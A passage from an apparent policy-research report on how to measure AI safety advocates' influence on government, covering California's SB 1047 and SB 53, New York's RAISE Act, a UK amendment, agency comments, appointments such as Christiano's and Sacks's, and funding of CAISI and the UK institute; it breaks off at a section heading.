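The amendments are easier to trace. In June, after complaints from open-source developers, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and stopped the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the division and criminal penalties for false statements, limited the penalties that could be imposed before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". He said the changes answered the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told Governor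 Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the text, because its request came before the changes and the bill's author acknowledged it. How to interpret the August amendments again depends on who counts as an AI safety advocate. If Anthropic does, advocates weakened a bill they had written, but if it counts as part of the industry, the amendments were a concession to the advocates' opponents.

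The sponsors got their text through both houses of the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend rules for frontier models. Wiener tried again in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, joined by the Secure AI Project. In June the governor's group recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In July Wiener amended the bill to require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

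The whistleblower protections and CalCompute were carried over from SB 1047, so the sponsors can reasonably claim some credit for them. The transparency rules could have come from several sources. SB 1047 had required safety protocols, the governor's experts had recommended disclosure, and the largest developers had already published their own safety frameworks. The wording of these sources would overlap because they all described the same practices.

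The July version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that section in September. Technology companies probably requested the removal, since they had fought audit requirements in other bills, but amendment histories don't show who requested a change. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not make them liable for harm a model causes.

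Other states have begun to copy California's SB 53. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces its text, while most of the other states' frontier bills add provisions of their own. Because the Massachusetts bill also copies SB 53's omissions, it extends to another state the influence of both SB 53's sponsors and whoever had the audits removed.

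### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in 2025. Encode campaigned for the bill, but New York, unlike California, does not list outside sponsors, so it is harder to establish who contributed text. Early drafts required annual audits and protected employees who reported dangers, but legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill in June. The version they passed still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

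Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The agreed version replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added an oversight office.

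In New York, text copied from SB 53, a bill that safety groups had sponsored, replaced stronger provisions in the June version of the state's bill. Governor Hochul asked for the change after opponents had lobbied her. A program comparing the final law with SB 53 would detect heavy copying and could easily count it as a second success for the safety groups. Whether they gained or lost depends on what Hochul would otherwise have done. They gained a law if she would have vetoed the bill, but lost a ban and most of the fines if she would have signed the June version.

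### A British amendment drafted with ControlAI

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel supports ControlAI's campaign and drafted the amendment with the group's input, according to the assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who work with ControlAI. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

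NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened human life, national security or critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. That requirement closely follows the statement ControlAI asks politicians to sign, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. The similarity supports the account of how Sobel drafted the clause, but the group's own draft would show its contribution much more precisely.

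The assessment describes NC12 as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but it also says the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment by May. MPs can propose amendments without the government's support, and most such amendments fail. NC12 is strong evidence that ControlAI can get its ideas into a parliamentary document. It would be evidence of influence on policy if ministers accepted the clause or offered a weaker version to avoid a vote.

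### Comments to agencies

Advocates can also send text to the agencies that write detailed rules. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. They also request comments on questions that may never lead to a rule.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 such proposals and requests concerning AI. They began with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and supplementary files, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and modelled how the number of citations varied by type of organisation, holding comment length constant.

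Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

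These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence through public comments. They do not show that companies lack influence, since a company may not need to cite sources if officials already rely on its expertise. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, but a group can also cite many sources in support of a single demand. The study does not report results for AI safety groups separately or measure whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

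Research on other rules suggests that an agency's own citations would also be a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. An advocacy group that counts its mentions in a final rule may therefore be counting comments that did not change the binding text.

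The Trump administration's 2025 request for ideas on its AI Action Plan received more than 10,000 comments, but that number is a poor guide to their influence. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments in which an animation artist and a small-business owner attack OpenAI and Google for seeking exemptions from copyright law, which both companies had requested in their own submissions on the plan. Tran and colleagues removed duplicates because research on earlier rules found that such mass campaigns had little measurable effect.

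The final plan addressed some of the companies' requests but not others. OpenAI and Google wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, and the plan proposed steering federal money away from states with "burdensome" rules. It did not adopt the two companies' copyright requests. Anthropic had asked for government testing of models for national security risks and for stronger controls on chip exports. The plan included both, and Anthropic said publicly that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The overlap shows preference attainment, but the statement comes from an interested party, and the government might have included both measures anyway because it already tested models through an institute and restricted chip exports.

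### Other explanations for shared wording

When a bill shares wording with an advocacy group's text, the group may have copied the bill. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, but four of the bills that resembled it date from that year, and some of them were probably written first. The group may have borrowed from those bills, or the group and the legislators may both have borrowed from earlier privacy bills. Legislators may instead have amended their bills after the model appeared, since Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each one. Comparing the dated versions would show whether the shared wording came before the model.

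Sometimes the common source is missing. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes a system that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs the template they may have come from. This can expose a hidden model bill, but it does not identify who wrote it. Two AI bills might resemble each other because the same advocacy group approached both sponsors, or because both sponsors' staff copied a third state's law.

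Legislators also look for text that serves aims they already have. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* describes research by Mary Kroeger, who found that conservative legislators were more likely to introduce ALEC's models. ALEC probably did not make them conservative. Kroeger also found that legislators with more experience and resources used the models more, whereas Burgess and colleagues attribute copying largely to a lack of resources and expertise. In either case, the group may have affected how detailed a bill was or how soon it appeared, but not whether the legislator wanted one. Sobel already supported ControlAI's campaign when he drafted NC12, so ControlAI may have affected its detail or timing rather than his wish for it.

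Influence can also leave no copied text, as when a company persuades a legislator to delete a clause. The deletions from SB 1047 may have mattered more than anything its opponents could have added. Researchers can detect such influence by comparing successive versions of a bill with the dated letters that groups sent about it. The case for influence is fairly strong if a group asked for an unusual change, nobody else had asked for it, and the change appeared soon afterwards. It is stronger still if the legislator had previously defended the deleted clause.

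## Appointments to government posts

An advocate who takes a government job may write the official version of a document instead of only sending officials a draft. New officials also bring beliefs about which risks matter and contacts they can ask for advice. Journalists and critics therefore often treat appointments as a sign of influence. Appointments are fairly easy to count because governments announce most senior ones, but the posts differ greatly in power.

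Political appointees can set policy, and they usually leave when the government changes. Technical staff run tests and write guidance, often under successive governments. Members of advisory bodies make recommendations that officials can ignore. Fellows work in a government office for a limited time, often a year, while an outside organisation pays them. Some people fit more than one description, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and give them authority.

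### Matheny in the White House

Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and now RAND's chief executive, held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he used the 1970 law to hire Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on chip exports to China, which many safety advocates support.

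In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that advisers hired this way could be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of the center's work, but the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan says he followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Matheny left government about four months before it issued its first broad chip controls, in October 2022. A year later, according to the Washington Examiner, he told a meeting at RAND that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action. He was crediting his own organisation, so the claim needs checking. If he was right, some of his influence came after he left government, and a count of his time in office would miss it.

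### Christiano at the US institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as testing frontier models for capabilities that could threaten national security and advising on how to reduce those risks.

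VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources, who said that colleagues feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano was one of seven people on the leadership team that Raimondo announced. The others included a Stanford political scientist and several people with long government careers, so the movement was represented in the institute's leadership but did not control it.

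Christiano kept a post at the institute after Trump took office. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at the institute, by then renamed CAISI. It said he would recuse himself from all model evaluations, the work Raimondo had hired him to do. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he "served" at CAISI, which suggests he had already left.

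In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. A federal adviser under Trump therefore held one of the movement's central beliefs. There is little sign that Trump had come to share it, since that same month he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

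### Hogarth and the British institute

Britain gave people who worried about catastrophic risk more senior roles. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that governments should slow the race towards "God-like AI". Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, both machine learning researchers, led the early technical work. Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind later became chief scientist, and Jade Leung from OpenAI became chief technology officer.

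These appointments outlasted the government that made them. Labour kept Hogarth as chair after winning the July 2024 election, and in 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer made Leung his adviser on AI. Her promotion by a second governing party is better evidence of lasting trust than the original appointments, though Starmer may have valued her expertise more than her views on risk.

### Four leaders at CAISI

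The American institute has had much less stable leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff and left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. NIST's director had also just left, so neither body had a permanent head, as Fortune (2025) noted.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else during his onboarding. A researcher could record this as either the appointment or the rejection of a safety researcher. The rejection is probably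 more informative, since the department had already judged him qualified.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), although the department's April announcement had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become NIST's director in June, took over as acting head.

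The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November 8. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If so, even a permanent director might have less authority than the title implies.

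### David Sacks and the other side

A count of safety advocates in government is of little use without a count of their opponents. The most important opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) calls him and Sriram Krishnan, another investor, key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Both worked to stop states from regulating AI.

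Sacks started in January 2025 and announced on March 26, 2026 that he was stepping down. He was a special government employee, a status that let him remain a partner at his investment firm but limited him to 130 days of government work in any 365. Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress asked in a letter how many days he had worked, since 167 business days had already passed (Senator Warren's office, 2025). His firm said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

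He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. This is formally a weaker role, but Reuters reported that it would let him make recommendations on a wider range of technology. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI's risks. Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June. Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official who had worked with both men, was expected to carry on their work.

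In October 2026 Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies three other members, none from the safety movement. One, Scott Kupor, had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan had also worked.

### The Horizon fellowships

Horizon's fellows are the most disputed group, because critics say a donor bought their access. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave the programme $11.8 million in 2023, after an initial grant from Open Philanthropy.

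Fifteen placements over several years is few for a Congress of 535 voting members, but the fellows worked in offices important to AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time, and fellows at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, received offers to continue in government.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that fellows should not draft laws that could benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy, one of those backers, had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office, wanted the fellows' funding sources fully disclosed.

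Horizon denies that it pursues policy goals. It also says that it has many donors, does not direct fellows to particular offices, and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. Open Philanthropy says that it played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, it wrote on its website that they would help with "drafting legislation", so it expected them to have a role in policy.

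The best way to test the critics' charge is to examine what the host offices did. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign buyers. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Many Republicans already wanted to keep such chips from China, so Banks may not have needed persuading. Researchers could compare offices that hosted a fellow with those that requested one but did not get one, since both groups wanted a fellow's help.

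### Months weighted by authority

Counting heads would make Burns's four days equal to Sacks's fourteen months. A better measure multiplies the time each person served by the authority of the post:

score = months in post × authority weight

To weight appointments, researchers need a scale that they fix before they look at the results. One possible scale has five levels: fellows who work under supervision (1), people who lead technical work (2), heads of an institute (3), senior White House staff (4) and the president's lead adviser on AI (5). The table compares using the level itself as the weight with doubling the weight at each level (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16).

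| Person or group | Months | Level | Score with level as weight | Score with doubling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Horizon fellows in Congress | 180 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Christiano | 29 | 2 | 58 | 58 |
| Hogarth | 20 | 3 | 60 | 80 |
| Krishnan | 17 | 4 | 68 | 136 |
| Matheny | 15 | 4 | 60 | 120 |
| Sacks | 14 | 5 | 70 | 224 |
| Burns | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The figure for the fellows assumes that each served for one year. The count of Christiano's months ends with his recusal in September 2026, and the count of Hogarth's ends in February 2025, when the government renamed the British institute.

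Counting only months in post, Sacks ranks below everyone except Burns. If each month is weighted by the level of the post, he leads the other individuals, but their scores are so close that a few extra months could change the order. If the weight doubles with each level, he outscores all fifteen fellows combined. A researcher could therefore make the safety movement look more influential by choosing equal weights, or less influential by choosing steep ones. Studies should publish results under both weightings and rely only on conclusions that hold under both.

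Deciding whom to count matters just as much. With doubling weights, the American safety side (the fellows, Christiano, Matheny and Burns) scores about 359, and Sacks and Krishnan together score 360. If we accept Horizon's account of its fellows, we should leave them out, which cuts the safety side to 179, about half the other side's total. The two sides also served mostly under different presidents, so equal totals would not mean that they had balanced each other.

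Time in post is uncertain for part-time officials. If Sacks worked 130 days, or about six months full-time, his doubling score falls from 224 to 96, below Matheny's. Counting calendar months is probably fairer in his case, because officials who wanted his approval would have waited for it. The measure also misses informal power. Christiano's title did not change when he stopped working on evaluations, but his score for the following months should be lower.

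### Do officials' backgrounds change their decisions?

Research on other officials suggests that their backgrounds affect how they act, within limits. Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) found that central bankers who had worked in private banks tended to produce lower inflation than those who had made their careers in government. But central bankers have unusual freedom to act on their views. Christiano had much less, since he could test a model but could not stop a company from releasing it.

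An appointee's background may affect only the decisions most closely related to it. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared male and female American judges in 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, men were about ten percentage points less likely than women to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men were more likely to side with that person when a woman sat on the same panel, so one member can affect how colleagues vote. By analogy, a safety researcher at a testing institute might change which dangers the institute tests for without affecting whether Congress regulates AI.

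Staff can matter too. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) found that offices that had exchanged senior staff voted more alike than their other characteristics would predict. This gives some support to Horizon's critics, but its fellows are mostly junior and temporary. Staff also choose employers they agree with, and that effect is difficult to remove completely from the results.

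### When the policy comes before the person

Governments often decide on a policy before choosing someone to carry it out. In October 2023, almost six months before Christiano's appointment, Biden's executive order directed NIST to work on the risk that AI could help people create chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. If his appointment was a result of the order, crediting the movement with both would count the same success twice.

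Few people had the skills for these posts. Christiano had started one of the first projects to test frontier models independently of their developers, so a government that wanted such tests had good reason to hire him whatever it thought about the risk of extinction. The Trump administration's choices support this explanation. It kept Christiano and initially picked Burns, even though it had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. It then dropped Burns, which suggests that links to Anthropic could outweigh scarce expertise once the company had become a political opponent.

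Policy can also move towards safety advocates' positions when they hold no senior posts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that regulations would no longer limit innovators in the name of national security. In June 2026 he imposed export controls on Anthropic that, according to Axios, effectively created a licensing regime that might extend to other developers. The controls matched the advocates' aims at most partially, since advocates had wanted licences that depended on safety tests and covered every frontier developer. Still, anyone judging the administration by its appointments would have expected it to move away from licensing.

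## Funding and powers of government AI institutes

A government AI institute needs money to hire testers and access to the models it is supposed to test. Observers often treat an institute's budget as a sign of how seriously a government takes catastrophic risk, and therefore of how successful AI safety advocates have been. However, writers often confuse four kinds of US budget figure, and none of them shows what an institute is allowed to do.

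### Requests, authorisations, appropriations and spending

A request is the funding the president asks Congress for. An authorisation is a law that lets a programme exist and often includes a suggested funding level, but the money itself comes from an appropriation. The agency then commits the money (an "obligation" in budget documents) by hiring people and signing contracts, and pays the bills later.

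An agency's requested and appropriated budgets can differ greatly. *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, a cut of about $628 million. Congress instead appropriated $1,847.1 million. A researcher would infer a steep decline in the agency's funding from the request but strong growth from the appropriation.

The increase in NIST's funding is also misleading, because funding for the agency's own laboratory programmes, which include its AI work, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. MacKenzie welcomed "a major increase in appropriations" for NIST in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the agency's advisers the figures in *NIST Budget Update*. The total rose by $690 million from fiscal 2025,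 but $663 million of that was for projects that legislators had picked individually, many of them outside NIST.

Spending can also differ from appropriations. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million of it. The next year Congress gave it $56 million, and NIST planned to commit $70 million, presumably by using unspent money from earlier years. Its AI commitments would therefore rise by 83%, while its AI appropriation rose by 10%.

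### CAISI's budget since 2024

Congress first set aside money for the institute in fiscal 2024, when it allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer rights group, pointed out that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in the same year and then extended both decisions through fiscal 2025.

In the statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress asked NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, which tests frontier models. Because the $10 million was only a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less without departing from those instructions.

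| Fiscal year (from October) | Money for the institute | Changes in its name and role |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | Becomes CAISI |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Signs agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI; has no role in the June executive order |
| 2027 | $27 million requested; appropriation not settled | Has another new name by November |

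The 2027 request is the first sign of real growth. NIST asked to add $16 million to what it called CAISI's existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal gave the total as $28 million. The difference probably comes from using different baselines. NIST's AI request is $17 million above what Congress enacted for 2026, but $16 million above that budget adjusted for pay rises and other costs.

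Congress had not settled NIST's 2027 funding by early December. The House's draft would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that negotiations were continuing and that stopgap funding would expire on December 11. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's funding, so the most recent full-year figure for CAISI is still "up to $10 million".

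### Adjusting for prices and for the number of models

A flat budget buys less each year. If prices rise by 3% a year, $10 million in fiscal 2026 is worth about $9.4 million in 2024 money. Growth in the number of models to be tested matters more:

real money per model = budget ÷ (price index × number of models)

If the institute had ten models to test in fiscal 2024 and 20 in fiscal 2026, its funding per model would fall from $1 million to about $470,000 in 2024 money, even with the same appropriation. On the same assumption about prices, the $27 million request is worth about $24.7 million in 2024 money, so it would raise spending per model only if the number of models were less than two and a half times its fiscal 2024 level.

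There is no agreed count of the models that need testing. A researcher could count every new frontier model, only those from American developers, or each major update as well. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once. The effort per test also changes, since testing an AI agent that works for hours takes more work than checking a chatbot's answers, though AI can automate some of the testing.

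NIST's target was for CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the budget increase and four without it. That is $3.4 million per report with the increase and $2.75 million without it. These figures suggest that NIST did not expect output to grow as fast as the budget, but the calculation is crude because CAISI also does research, helps write standards and runs tests that it does not publish.

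### Powers a budget does not show

Access to models matters as much as funding. CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse or withdraw. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, but do not let CAISI block a release.

The institute also has a weak legal basis. The executive branch created it, so the executive branch can rename it, give its work to another agency or close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a pending bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, would make it harder to close. The bill would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The center would expire five years after the bill became law.

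Under the bill, testing would remain voluntary. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not release a developer's information without its consent. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. The director also could not make or enforce rules. But the bill would give the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the center to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

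The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. It would not cap the number of ordinary staff. The exception could matter a great deal, because most of the scientists and engineers in NIST's 2027 request would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000, far less than leading AI companies pay. NIST wanted to add 34 posts, whose salaries would use less than a quarter of the $16 million. Much of the rest would pay for research contracts, outside services and equipment.

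Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, said he also supported a higher figure.

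The withdrawn amendment would only have authorised $100 million, and a later appropriation could have ignored that figure. Reporting the withdrawal as a defeat for the advocates could therefore wrongly suggest that they lost available money. The bill's $20 million is less than the $27 million the Trump administration requested for 2027. That lower authorisation would not necessarily stop Congress from appropriating more, but it could give appropriators a reason to choose the lower number.

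As of late August, PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors for the bill and no roll-call vote. Other bills contain similar provisions. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a larger proposed package that would also override many state AI laws, and the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a section on CAISI. If CAISI gets a permanent legal basis only through a deal that overrides California's and New York's frontier AI laws, it would be a mistake to count that as a success for safety advocates without also counting the loss of those laws.

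### More money and less authority in 2026

In 2026 CAISI's prospects for funding improved while its public role shrank. It announced the new testing agreements in early May, but a source told Axios that it was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its executive order. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that the June order gave CAISI no role. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The same agencies were to design a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before public release.

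On June 10, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of leading models. Six days later, Gates and Szakal were still presenting the plan to more than double CAISI's budget. The request included $5 million for research and "the publishing of evaluations of frontier models". If the instruction stands, CAISI could receive all the money and still miss its target of eight published reports.

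By November the organisation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News described it as "tiny" and confirmed that it had stopped publishing its research. The new name sounds closer to the safety movement's concerns than "Standards and Innovation" does, but the change came with no known power to deal with superintelligence.

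There are less gloomy explanations for some of this. A government that took the danger seriously might keep evaluations secret because published details of what a model can do might help an attacker. Officials might also have more influence on decisions if they reported informally to the White House than if they worked at a standards agency whose reports few people read. But informal reporting would make them less independent, and outsiders could not check whether anyone acted on their findings. The new voluntary system has the same problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not released it.

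Influence would therefore appear to grow in 2026 if measured only by the budget request, but to decline if measured by public authority. Researchers should report the two measures separately, because combining them into a single score would require deciding how many dollars compensate for losing the right to publish, and any answer would be arbitrary.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain has spent much more. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. This was start-up money, so comparing it directly with CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million exaggerates the difference. By 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, many from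 leading AI companies and universities.

The British remit has changed as well. When ministers announced the taskforce, they wanted it to build up Britain's own AI capability and encourage the use of AI, as well as make AI safe. It soon concentrated on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, emphasised crime and national security, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on loss of control continued. The institute has used a larger budget than CAISI's to build expertise, but like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to stop a release.

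In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own AI safety institute, or about C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. Comparing the five-year total with CAISI's funding exaggerates the difference, so researchers need to convert such totals into annual figures before comparing countries.

The European Union is different because its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Depending on how often the Commission uses these powers, even a small office could affect a developer more than a large institute that lacks them.

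### Whose influence a budget reflects

AI safety advocates asked for these institutes, but so did many others. The organisations that pressed House appropriators to fund CAISI fully for 2027 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI Policy Network, but also Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and a software industry association. According to Goldman, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called CAISI underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. In Barry's terms, the advocates were lucky, because with so many allies they had a good chance of getting some of what they wanted even without trying.

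Companies have their own reasons to support a government testing institute. An evaluation can reassure customers, and a national institute strengthens the argument that states do not need their own rules. The House bill closely fits those interests because it keeps testing voluntary, protects companies' information and prevents regulators from using it. Security agencies want to know which models could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, and legislators of both parties want to know how Chinese models compare with American ones.

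NIST's justification for the 2027 increase mentions cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and America's "technological and marketplace dominance". Of the $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing, including for national security threats, and the remaining $5 million would also promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Safety advocates share the worry about biological weapons, but the justification does not mention their more distinctive fear, that AI could escape human control. This is decent evidence that national security and competition with China helped to justify the request. It is weaker evidence about private motives, because an official who feared losing control of AI might still use the arguments most likely to persuade this administration.

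Advocates may have had the most influence before the institutes had budgets to measure. They argued for testing frontier models when few officials had thought about it, and some built the first tests. Once the institutes existed, companies, security officials and legislators had their own reasons to keep them. To isolate the advocates' contribution, researchers could look at how much the institutes spend on risks that other supporters rarely mention, such as loss of control. American budget documents do not give that figure, and it is harder to estimate when an institute no longer publishes its research.

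## Catastrophic-risk language in officials' statements

Catastrophic-risk language means statements that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Few politicians spoke this way before 2023, so advocates and their critics both treat it as a sign that the movement's ideas have reached government. Researchers can search a whole legislature's records for it, which they cannot do for private meetings. But officials also use this language to mock it, and researchers who count carelessly can record that mockery as alarm.

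### Word lists, classifiers and language models

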